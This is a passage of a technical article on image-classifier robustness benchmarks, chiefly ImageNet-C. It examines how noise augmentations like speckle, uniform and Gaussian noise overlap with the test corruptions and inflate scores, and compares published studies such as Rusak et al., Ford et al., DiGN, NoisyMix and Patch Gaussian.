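# Noise augmentations that nearly match the test corruptions in image-robustness benchmarks, and how to compare them fairly

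## ImageNet-C, its rules and its noise corruptions

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine". Researchers commonly train and test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The test photographs look much like the training ones, but pictures in actual use are often worse because of sensor grain in low light, poor focus or fog. In this area of machine learning, robustness means how well a classifier copes with such damage. A corruption is a fixed change that testers make to images to measure robustness.

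A common way to make a classifier more robust is augmentation, which randomly changes the training images so that the network learns to ignore such changes. A network trained on grainy images will probably do well on grainy test images, but that result doesn't show how it will handle fog. This overlap between training and test images is easy to spot when both use the same grain, but harder when the augmentation has a different name from every test corruption and yet produces nearly the same images. Noise is especially prone to this problem because many methods of generating random grain produce similar results.

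### The benchmark and its rules

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. The result is 75 damaged copies of the same set of photographs. The 15 types fall into four categories:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
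- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation and JPEG compression

The corruption is barely visible at the mildest severities, but at the strongest it can hide the object completely. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering a network's internal representation of images, leaves out severity 5 for this reason.

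ImageNet-C was designed to test classifiers on corruptions they had not seen before. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that people handle such changes easily, giving the example of a new Instagram filter. They therefore ask researchers to train on ImageNet, plus any other training sets they like, but not on the ImageNet-C corruptions. They only call training on the test corruptions "discouraged", however, and ask anyone who does it to state so clearly. They allow "other distortions (e.g., uniform noise)" and routine augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, though they acknowledge that cropping overlaps with the translations in ImageNet-P, a sister benchmark of small frame-to-frame changes.

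Their stated reason is that fitting the test corruptions directly would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. They cite earlier work in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not cope with other blurs, and fine-tuning on specific corruptions did not generalise. A high score from such training would therefore show little about how a model handles corruptions it was not trained on.

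Researchers still need something to tune their methods on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (more or less colourful images). These are for "model validation and sounder experimentation", where validation means choosing settings, such as the strength of an augmentation, before the final test. A validation corruption is only useful if results on it predict results on the test, so speckle noise has to resemble the three test noises. That resemblance also makes it awkward to train on. The protocol's wording doesn't forbid this, since speckle noise is not one of the 15 test corruptions and "other distortions" are allowed.

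The distinction between the 15 corruptions and the extra four has also become less clear with use. *SwordBench* describes ImageNet-C as a set of 19 corruptions. This is harmless in work unrelated to noise augmentation, but averaging over all 19 would test a speckle-trained classifier on its own training noise.

### CE and mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by the error of AlexNet, a 2012 network that serves as the yardstick. Write E(s, c) for the share of images that the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's share. The corruption error is

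CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + E(3, c) + E(4, c) + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + A(3, c) + A(4, c) + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error is the plain average over the 15 test corruptions:

mCE = [CE(Gaussian noise) + CE(shot noise) + … + CE(JPEG)] / 15

Authors usually multiply both by 100. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

A hypothetical classifier with errors of 45, 55, 65, 80 and 90% on Gaussian noise at the five severities has a total of 335. AlexNet's average error on Gaussian noise is 88.6%, so its total is 443, and the classifier's CE is 100 × 335/443, or about 76. A ResNet-50, the standard mid-sized network in this literature, has a CE of 80 on Gaussian noise when trained only on clean images. That corresponds to an average error rate of about 71%, which is 80% of AlexNet's 88.6%.

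Noise makes up three of the 15 terms, so a method that takes 30 points off each noise CE and changes nothing else lowers mCE by 6. That is a large drop for this benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for the plain ResNet-50 and 69.3 for one also trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of training images repainted in the styles of artworks. Training on speckle noise can lower the noise CEs by about 30 points. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports that it takes the CEs on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise from 80, 82 and 83 to 51, 47 and 55. This is the reason for using a non-noise score, which is the average over the 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions.

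Because mCE divides a model's error by AlexNet's, it gives noise gains somewhat less weight than an average of plain accuracies does. AlexNet's error is highest on the three noise corruptions (88.6, 89.4 and 92.3%) and lowest on brightness (56.5%), so cutting a model's error by ten percentage points lowers its CE by about 11 points on Gaussian noise and about 18 on brightness. Both measures are in use, and they can rank methods differently. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, use accuracy as their main measure and put mCE in an appendix.

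Baseline scores also vary with the codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues used a different codebase to train a ResNet-50 that scored 80.6 instead of 76.7, a gap of almost four points before any augmentation is added. The benchmark's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, includes a warning about this discrepancy next to its leaderboard. It also includes advice to look up all 15 results for each method, because some methods help on certain corruptions and hurt on others, and some are "exceptional against noise corruptions".

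### Five kinds of noise

Three of the noises below are in the test, speckle noise is one of the extra corruptions, and uniform noise is in neither set. Pixel values x run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and each colour channel of each pixel gets its own random draw. The settings are the ones YAMLE uses for full-sized images. YAMLE is a machine-learning library whose corruption module adapts the released ImageNet-C code. Rusak and colleagues list the same five levels for Gaussian noise.

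| Noise | New pixel value | Setting at severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x + g, with g normal, mean 0, standard deviation σ | σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Shot (Poisson) | k / c, with k a Poisson count of mean c·x | c = 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| Impulse | 0 or 1 with total probability p, otherwise x | p = 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |
| Speckle | x·(1 + g), with g normal, mean 0, standard deviation σ | σ = 0.15, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45, 0.6 |
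| Uniform | x + u, with u equally likely anywhere from −a to a | no official settings |

In every case a last step clips the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

Gaussian noise imitates a sensor in low light. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete packets, which a pixel effectively counts. A smaller c means fewer packets and a noisier count. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise and can be caused by bit errors. Speckle noise is multiplicative, rather than additive like Gaussian noise, so brighter pixels get more of it.

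How alike are they? The standard deviation of the new pixel value gives a first answer. For Gaussian noise it is σ whatever the pixel. For shot noise it is √(x/c), because a Poisson count of mean c·x has variance c·x, and dividing the count by c divides the variance by c². For speckle noise it is σ·x. At severity 3, before clipping:

| Noise | Dark pixel (x = 0.1) | Mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) | Bright pixel (x = 0.9) |
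|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Shot | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Speckle | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.315 |

On mid-grey at severity 3, speckle and Gaussian noise both add a normal random number, with standard deviations of 0.175 and 0.18 respectively, a difference of less than 3%. Across the five severities, speckle noise on mid-grey has standard deviations of 0.075, 0.10, 0.175, 0.225 and 0.30, all slightly below the corresponding Gaussian settings.

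The differences appear at the ends of the brightness range. On the dark pixel Gaussian noise is five times as strong as speckle noise, and a night scene with speckle noise stays nearly clean in the shadows. On the bright pixel speckle noise is the strongest, but clipping removes much of the gap because a pixel at 0.9 has little room to get brighter. The standard deviations after clipping are about 0.14 for Gaussian noise, 0.18 for shot noise and 0.22 for speckle noise. Shot noise is between the other two in how fast it grows with brightness. From the dark pixel to the bright one, again before clipping, Gaussian noise stays the same, shot noise triples and speckle noise grows ninefold. Training on speckle noise therefore also means training on something quite close to shot noise.

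Unlike the other noise corruptions, impulse noise leaves most values untouched, changing only 9% of them at severity 3. Its standard deviation on mid-grey at that severity is still similar to theirs, at 0.15.

Hendrycks and Dietterich name uniform noise as an example of an allowed augmentation. Uniform noise on [−a, a] has a standard deviation of a/√3, so a = 0.31 matches the strength of Gaussian noise at severity 3. The distribution has a different shape, with no tails, but this seems to make little difference to classifiers. Rusak and colleagues added noise in a random direction to each test image and increased it until a ResNet-50 misclassified the image. The median length of the noise needed was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised these to 74.8 and 74.9, so it protected about equally against both. On this evidence, uniform noise is about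 as close to Gaussian noise, a test corruption, as an augmentation can get without being the same.

Uniform noise may well have been allowed because it seemed harmless in 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich had tried it in stability training, which rewards a network for giving the same prediction with and without the noise. Every version they tried had a worse mCE than the plain ResNet-50, and none improved robustness to the test noises. But their largest a was 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.058, which is weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in the benchmark. The trial therefore shows that faint uniform noise does not help in stability training, but not whether stronger noise would.

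### Exact and near overlap

Exact overlap means that a test corruption is also used as a training augmentation, even at a different strength. Training on Gaussian noise is a clear example. Rusak and colleagues trained one model at σ = 0.5, above the strongest test setting of 0.38, and still put its overall ImageNet-C accuracy in brackets to mark the overlap. Near overlap means that the augmentation produces images very similar to those of a test corruption but is not itself one of the test corruptions. Speckle noise and uniform noise are clear examples.

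Comparing the list of training augmentations with the list of test corruptions reveals exact overlap, but near overlap is a matter of degree and cannot be judged from names alone. Rusak and colleagues added speckle noise training as a further baseline because Gaussian noise is in the test set. This avoids the exact overlap but not the near overlap. The same problem arises outside noise. AugMix, an augmentation that mixes chains of simple image operations, leaves out contrast, brightness and several other operations to keep training and test apart. But it keeps posterize, which reduces the number of brightness levels and produces images that look like JPEG compression.

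"Very similar" therefore needs a measure. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed one and found a strong correlation between an augmentation's similarity to a corruption and the trained network's performance on that corruption. Near overlap matters in practice because it raises scores in the same way as exact overlap, and the official rules do not require anyone to declare it.

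Near overlap is not cheating, because a classifier that learns to cope with sensor noise by training on speckle noise is useful to anyone whose camera produces noisy images. But it is a mistake to treat the classifier's mCE as a forecast of its performance on corruptions it has never seen.

### JPEG files or corruptions in memory

One can test a network on the released images, or apply the corruption code to clean ImageNet images in memory and pass the results straight to the network. The two tests differ because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the released images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a released image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. The README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces strongly recommends the released images, because everyone then tests on identical images.

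The difference sounds pedantic. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that it can decide the result. They trained an Inception v3 network on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to σ = 0.4. On Gaussian noise at severity 5 it was 57% accurate in memory and 10% accurate on the JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images. Averaged over the five severities, the accuracies with clean training and with noise training were:

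| Corruption | In memory: clean → noise training | JPEG files: clean → noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 → 67.5 | 36.6 → 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 → 67.5 | 34.3 → 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 → 66.4 | 34.7 → 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 → 43.4 | 31.1 → 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 → 39.4 | 19.3 → 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 → 33.0 | 30.1 → 33.1 |

Noise training raises accuracy on the three noises by 27 to 29 points when the corrupted images are tested in memory, but by only 3 to 4.5 points on the compressed files. The gain on glass blur falls much less, from 13 points to 10.5. Compression also lowers accuracy on the blurs, but it does so for both networks, so the difference between them changes much less.

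A likely explanation is that JPEG saves space mainly by storing fine detail coarsely, and noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel is largely fine detail. Compression leaves the grain visible but changes its texture, and a network that learned one exact texture may not recognise the other. So even Gaussian noise added in training only nearly matches the noise in the released files.

The collapse does not always happen. Rusak and colleagues also tested on the JPEG files, and their ResNet-50, trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, kept its advantage. Their averages with and without the noise category imply that accuracy on the three noises rose from about 27% to about 59%. They used a different network, started from pretrained weights, left half of each batch clean and kept σ fixed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Still, scores on images corrupted in memory and scores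 on the JPEG files don't belong in the same column of a table, especially for a noise-trained model.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) counts the in-memory and on-disk versions of the corruptions as separate tests. Regenerated copies of ImageNet-C can also differ. TensorFlow offers a version that users build from their own copy of ImageNet. Its randomness is fixed so that each build comes out the same, but its release notes list later corrections to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding. Two papers that both used "ImageNet-C" may therefore have tested on different pixels, so a careful comparison starts by checking which version each paper used.

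## Training on Gaussian noise itself

A model trained on Gaussian noise will usually score well on Gaussian noise at test time, so its scores on the other 14 corruptions are more informative, especially those on the 12 that are not noise. Experiments from before ImageNet-C suggested that robustness to Gaussian noise was unlikely to transfer to other corruptions.

### Early experiments with single distortions

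In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took VGG-16, a network trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and continued training it from its existing weights (fine-tuning) on various mixtures of sharp and blurred images. The fine-tuning lasted three epochs, or passes through the training set. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

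| Test images | No blur training | Sharp + strong defocus | Strong defocus only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Moderate defocus | 81.5 | 85.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

In this study, training on defocus blur raised accuracy on camera shake by more than ten points but slightly lowered it on horizontal motion. Training on camera shake helped with every blur in the table. These results are more mixed than Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest when they cite the study as a case where training on one blur did not carry over to others. Leaving sharp images out of the training mixture did far more damage. It raised accuracy on strong defocus by half a point but lowered it on everything else, from 91% to 16% on sharp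 images.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, got a much less encouraging result with noise. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes such as dog and chair, so chance accuracy was 6.25%, and trained ResNet-50s from scratch on one distortion each. On the distortion it was trained on, each network outperformed the human observers tested in the laboratory. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people.

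Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions together, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. These networks reached 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise reached more than 70%. If this held generally, a near match between training and test noise would hardly matter, because training on one type of noise would give no protection against similar types.

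The noise in these experiments was extremely strong, however. Geirhos and colleagues converted the images to grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise between −w and w, with w as high as 0.9. Dividing the noise's standard deviation by the remaining contrast gives the equivalent strength on a full-contrast image, if one ignores clipping:

equivalent σ = (w / √3) / 0.3

At w = 0.2 this is 0.38, equal to the strongest Gaussian setting in ImageNet-C, and three levels were higher still, up to 1.73. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced between 10 and 95% of the pixels, whereas impulse noise in ImageNet-C replaces at most 27%. The networks were trained on the whole range of levels, so much of their training used images with very little visible content.

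### Gains on noise, losses on fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues used milder noise, drawing a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for every image, and trained their Inception v3 from scratch for 130 epochs. Their large gains on the in-memory versions of the three noises directly contradict the earlier result, because one of the three, impulse noise, is a form of salt-and-pepper noise.

Their overall average, which omits Gaussian noise but includes shot and impulse noise, rises from 45.0 to 52.6%. Without those two, the average over the nine remaining corruptions they could run in memory rises only from 46.4 to 49.4%, so the gain shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.0. Dropping only Gaussian noise, the one corruption named in the training recipe, therefore removes only a small part of the problem.

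Accuracy fell clearly on two corruptions, from 60.0 to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2 to 39.0% on contrast, which washes the image out. The losses grow with severity. Accuracy on contrast fell from 30.7 to 17.3% at severity 4, and accuracy on fog fell from 51.0 to 39.6% at severity 5. On the released JPEG files, both averages barely move because small gains at the mild severities offset small losses at the strong ones, so someone who tested only on those files could easily miss the problem.

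The same trade-off is severe on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Ford and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart of ImageNet-C. Training with σ up to 0.1 raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2% but cut accuracy on the contrast corruption from 92.2% to 58.9%. With σ up to 0.4, contrast accuracy fell to 41.5% and average accuracy to 74.7%, below that of the network trained without noise.

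Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied the same kind of noise training, again with σ up to 0.4, to a ResNet-50. Its average accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions, applied in memory, rose from 50.9 to 57.4%, but almost all of the improvement was on noise. Accuracy on the three noises rose from 43.3 to 68.5%, while the average over the nine other corruptions went from 53.5 to 53.7%. Among those nine, glass blur gained ten points, fog lost ten and contrast lost nine.

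### Fine-tuning at one noise level

Rusak and colleagues found a version that does better outside the noise category. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 30 to 90 epochs. In every batch, they added Gaussian noise to half the images, clipping the results to the valid pixel range, and left the other half clean. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.001, its value at the end of the original training, and they cut it once by a factor of ten. They tried nine values of σ, and about 0.5 worked best.

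They also trained a network with σ drawn at random from the five ImageNet-C levels, which range from 0.08 to 0.38. The table shows the accuracy (%) of both networks and other ResNet-50s on the JPEG files.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | 12 non-noise corruptions | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 39.2 | 42.3 | 29 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 45.2 | 46.6 | 41 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 | 41 |
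| Gaussian, five test levels | 49.2 | 45.2 | 67 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 58 |

The gain of 4.8 points outside the noise category is useful, and it slightly exceeds that of Stylized ImageNet, a much more elaborate augmentation. Accuracy rose from 27 to 38% on glass blur, from 45 to 55% on pixelation, from 53 to 62% on JPEG compression and from 39 to 47% on defocus blur. It fell from 46 to 44% on fog and did not change on contrast and brightness.

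Even so, about 60% of the 10.2-point overall gain comes from the three noises. Including them reverses the ranking against AugMix, which uses no noise. Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 is 1.1 points ahead of AugMix over all 15 corruptions but 3.3 points behind over the 12 non-noise corruptions.

The two Gaussian recipes show this more clearly, because their overall scores differ by only 0.2. Having trained on the exact test settings, the five-level network does nine points better on Gaussian noise, but it does nearly two points worse across the corruptions outside the noise category. Rusak and colleagues report this without explaining it. The most likely reason is that the five-level network trained on weaker noise. Its levels average σ = 0.20, so it could still use fine detail that noise at σ = 0.5 would have hidden. Its deficit is largest on defocus, glass and zoom blur and on pixelation, all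 of which destroy fine detail, and it does slightly better on fog and contrast. However, the two networks also differ in how varied their training noise was, and their scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

Rusak and colleagues chose σ by accuracy on ImageNet-C itself, rather than on the four extra corruptions intended for tuning. This probably inflated the result only a little, because they tuned a single setting and tried nine values. A σ of about 0.5 was also best on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits.

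Gaussian noise also combines well with Stylized ImageNet, a different kind of augmentation. Fine-tuning on both brought average accuracy on the non-noise corruptions to about 50.5%, level with AugMix, and removed the weak spots on fog and contrast, where accuracy rose to 57% and 53%.

### Why the studies disagree

Rusak and colleagues describe the transfer that Ford and colleagues found as very weak, but it wasn't much weaker than their own on the 12 non-noise corruptions. Averaging the published JPEG-file scores for these corruptions gives a rise from 39.4 to 43.4% for Ford and colleagues' Inception v3, a gain of 4.0 points compared with 4.8 for Rusak and colleagues. The studies differ much more on the noise corruptions, where the gains on the files were about four points in one study and about thirty in the other.

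The choice of network does not explain this. Rusak and colleagues also applied their recipe to an Inception v3, with σ fixed at 0.4, and its accuracy on Gaussian noise in the JPEG files rose from 42.0 to 60.8%. Ford and colleagues' network gained less than four points on the same files. Varying σ during training doesn't explain it either, since the five-level ResNet-50 varied σ and reached 67% on those files.

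The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the clean images and the starting point. Ford and colleagues added noise to every training image, though some of it was very faint, and their network's accuracy on clean photographs dropped from 75.9 to 74.2%. The fine-tuned Inception v3 improved slightly, from 77.2 to 78.1%. Rusak and colleagues also tried training from scratch for 120 epochs, with half the images still clean, and got worse results than with fine-tuning. They give no figures for that run, so we can't tell how much of the gap each factor explains.

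Severity is the best candidate to explain the near-chance scores of Geirhos and colleagues. Yin and colleagues ran a similar leave-one-out test on CIFAR-10-C at the benchmark's ordinary severities. A network trained on the other corruptions scored 90.2% on impulse noise, against 54.3% for a network with no such training. Its training set included shot and speckle noise, so near overlap explains part of the gain, but Geirhos and colleagues' network trained on everything except uniform noise had also seen another noise and still failed. The two studies also differ in classes, image sizes and training schedules, and none of these experiments changes severity alone.

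### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues use spatial frequency to explain why training on Gaussian noise improves accuracy on glass blur but reduces it on fog. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are slow changes across the picture, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly. The noise therefore obscures the high frequencies first, and a network trained on it learns to rely on the low ones. Blur and pixelation mainly destroy high frequencies, which the network no longer depends on, whereas fog and loss of contrast mainly alter the low frequencies it relies on.

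To test this, Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern of fixed strength to the test images and measured the error rate, one frequency at a time. An ordinary network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise made networks much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. On test images with random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one.

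They also trained ResNet-50s with a filter in front and no noise at all. A filter that removes high frequencies reproduced much of the trade-off, and one that removes low frequencies reversed it (accuracy in percent, corruptions applied in memory):

| Test corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian training | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
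| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |

The account does not fully explain the last row. Removing high frequencies raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by only four points, while noise training raised it by 25. So noise training shifts the network towards low frequencies, which helps with some corruptions and harms others, but it also improves the network's handling of pixel noise in particular. The second effect is much larger, and it inflates an average that includes three types of noise.

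Frequency is also not a reliable general guide to which augmentations will help, because training on noise with the same frequency profile as a corruption can lower accuracy on that corruption. Yin and colleagues built a "fog noise", random noise whose average strength at every frequency matches that of the fog corruption, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, as intended, but its accuracy on actual fog fell from 96.1 to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3 to 46.3% at severity 5. They tentatively suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry too much of a photograph's content.

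Yin and colleagues recommend more varied augmentation to avoid the trade-off. They tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image operations, after removing contrast and brightness to avoid exact overlap with the test corruptions. Its accuracy averaged 58.8% across the 12 corruptions they tested, slightly ahead of Gaussian training at 57.4%. On the nine that are not noise, it averaged 58.9%, compared with 53.7% for Gaussian training.

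### Is the other noise "unforeseen"?

Later methods build Gaussian noise into the training objective. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, proposed a method called DiGN. It trains the network to classify clean images correctly and adds a penalty when noise changes the prediction:

loss = L(x, y) + λ · average of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

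Here L is the usual classification loss on image x with label y, p(x) is the network's class probabilities for x, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The noise δ is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis leave Gaussian noise out of their scores "for fairness" and describe impulse, shot and speckle noise as unforeseen. On that basis they report gains of 4.2 to 18.4 points over earlier methods. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, allow a check (accuracy in percent):

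| Test noise | Ordinary training | AugMix | DiGN | DiGN's lead over AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (left out of the score) | 21.4 | 47.8 | 68.6 | 20.8 |
| Shot | 30.8 | 54.8 | 69.7 | 14.9 |
| Speckle | 32.3 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 13.8 |
| Impulse | 28.6 | 60.3 | 66.0 | 5.7 |

DiGN averages 68.4% on the three "unforeseen" noises and 68.6% on the noise it trained on. The two figures are also close on CIFAR-10 (90.9 and 91.1%) and Tiny ImageNet (39.5 and 39.9%). Shot and speckle noise are so similar to Gaussian noise that leaving Gaussian noise out of the test barely changes DiGN's score. DiGN's lead over AugMix is smallest on impulse noise, which leaves most pixels unchanged and so is least like the training noise. DiGN still leads there, so the method transfers to a different kind of noise, but the lead is far smaller than the headline range.

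Their own mathematics points the same way. For weak noise, the penalty is approximately

(σ_max² / 6) · Tr G(x)

where σ_max is the largest σ in training and G(x), the Fisher information matrix, describes how quickly the predictions change as the pixels change. Tr adds this up over all pixels. The derivation uses only the variance of the noise and its independence from pixel to pixel, not its bell shape. Weak uniform noise of the same variance would give the same penalty, so training against one is, to this approximation, training against the other.

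Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also chose the noise strength and λ to score well on the noise corruptions. "Unforeseen" is accurate only in the sense that the training images contained no shot, speckle or impulse noise.

Over all corruptions, AugMix beats DiGN in all four reported comparisons, for example by 63.2% to 59.2% with a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. Combining the two does best, at 66.6%, but the combination improves on AugMix by 13 points on noise and only about 1.5 points on the other corruptions.

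The consistency penalty contributes less to noise robustness than the noise does. Training on the noisy images without the penalty gave 65.5% accuracy on the three noises, compared with 68.4% with it. The difference was larger on clean images, where accuracy was 67.8% without the penalty and 72.8% with it. This fits the fine-tuning results, where networks that kept clean images in training became more robust without losing clean accuracy.

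Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, went further and combined noise with AugMix's operations, a consistency penalty and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. For two images x and x′ and a random blending weight m, the network receives

(1 + σ₁·a) · [m·x + (1 − m)·x′] + σ₂·b

where a and b are random numbers drawn for each value, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the strength of the noise. The method also applies this inside the network, to its intermediate layers. The σ₂ term is additive, like Gaussian noise, and the σ₁ term has the same multiplicative form as speckle noise. NoisyMix therefore has both an exact and a near overlap with the test.

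Erichson and colleagues disclose that NoisyMix trains on white noise, and beside each ImageNet-C average they report a second one that omits all three noise corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained with NoisyMix scores 52.3% overall, four points above AugMix's 48.3%. On the non-noise corruptions, the scores are 52.4% and 50.5%, a lead of 1.9 points. The paper's introduction and its discussion of the ImageNet results highlight the larger gain, but readers can calculate the smaller one from the results table.

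NoisyMix also scores 45.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes, against 41.0% for AugMix. ImageNet-R has no added pixel noise, so overlap with the noise corruptions cannot explain the lead. But the result is evidence for the whole combination and doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. On CIFAR-100-C, adding noise to a version of mixup raised average accuracy from 53.2% to 58.7%, but that average includes the noise corruptions.

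## Noise in patches, and replacing Gaussian with uniform noise

Adding Gaussian noise to whole training images can lower accuracy on clean photographs and on the fog and contrast corruptions. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid these losses by adding the noise to only part of each image. Their method, Patch Gaussian, overlaps exactly with ImageNet-C, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. The AugMix paper later replaced Patch Gaussian's noise with uniform noise for that reason, which raises the question of whether changing the distribution is enough to remove the advantage of training on a test corruption.

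### How Patch Gaussian works

For each training image, the method takes four steps:

1. Pick a random point in the image as the centre of a square patch.
2. Set the side of the patch, W, either to a fixed length or to a random length up to a maximum.
3. Draw a noise level σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum.
4. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value in the patch, and clip the results to the valid range.

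The rest of the image stays clean. A patch can extend past the edge, but only the part inside the image has any effect.

With a large enough W, this becomes whole-image Gaussian noise. With a very large σ, the noise hides everything in the patch, roughly like Cutout, an older augmentation that replaces a random square with the dataset's average colour. On CIFAR-10, Lopes and colleagues found that Cutout improved clean accuracy but not robustness to noise, while whole-image noise did the opposite. They wanted a method between the two that had both benefits.

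On ImageNet, with images 224 pixels wide, they settled on σ up to 1.0, with W up to 250 for ResNet-50 and fixed at 350 for ResNet-200, a much deeper network. Patches can extend past the image's edges, so the noise covers on average about a quarter of the image for ResNet-50 and about nine tenths for ResNet-200. The ResNet-200 version is therefore quite close to whole-image noise.

### Choosing the settings by accuracy under noise

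Lopes and colleagues first set a minimum clean accuracy, 76.0% for ResNet-50 and 78.5% for ResNet-200. Among the models that reached it, they chose the one with the highest

relative robustness = (average accuracy at σ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0) − clean accuracy

where the first term averages accuracy on images with Gaussian noise and the second is accuracy on uncorrupted images. They argue that this keeps the selection from overfitting to ImageNet-C.

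The argument holds for the 12 non-noise corruptions, because the choice didn't depend on results for corruptions such as fog or blur. That makes these scores more trustworthy than those of Rusak and colleagues, who chose σ by accuracy on ImageNet-C itself. The noise category is an exception because Gaussian noise is in the test set and three of the six levels are within the benchmark's range of 0.08 to 0.38. There, the procedure picks whatever works best on a test corruption, subject to a limit on clean accuracy.

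Lopes and colleagues also justify the measure by its correlation with mCE, citing Ford and colleagues. But the better noise accuracy predicts mCE, the closer choosing settings by noise accuracy comes to choosing them by mCE. Some correlation is also guaranteed, because three of the 15 terms in mCE are for noise corruptions.

The clean-accuracy limit also affects the comparison with whole-image noise. If no model reached the limit, Lopes and colleagues reported the one with the best clean accuracy. Their whole-image Gaussian ResNet-50 scored 75.6%, so it seems to have been chosen this way. Its σ only went up to 0.1, which on average is weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The noise inside Patch Gaussian's patches was up to ten times as strong, so its lead over this model is weak evidence that the patches themselves help.

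### The gain without the noise corruptions

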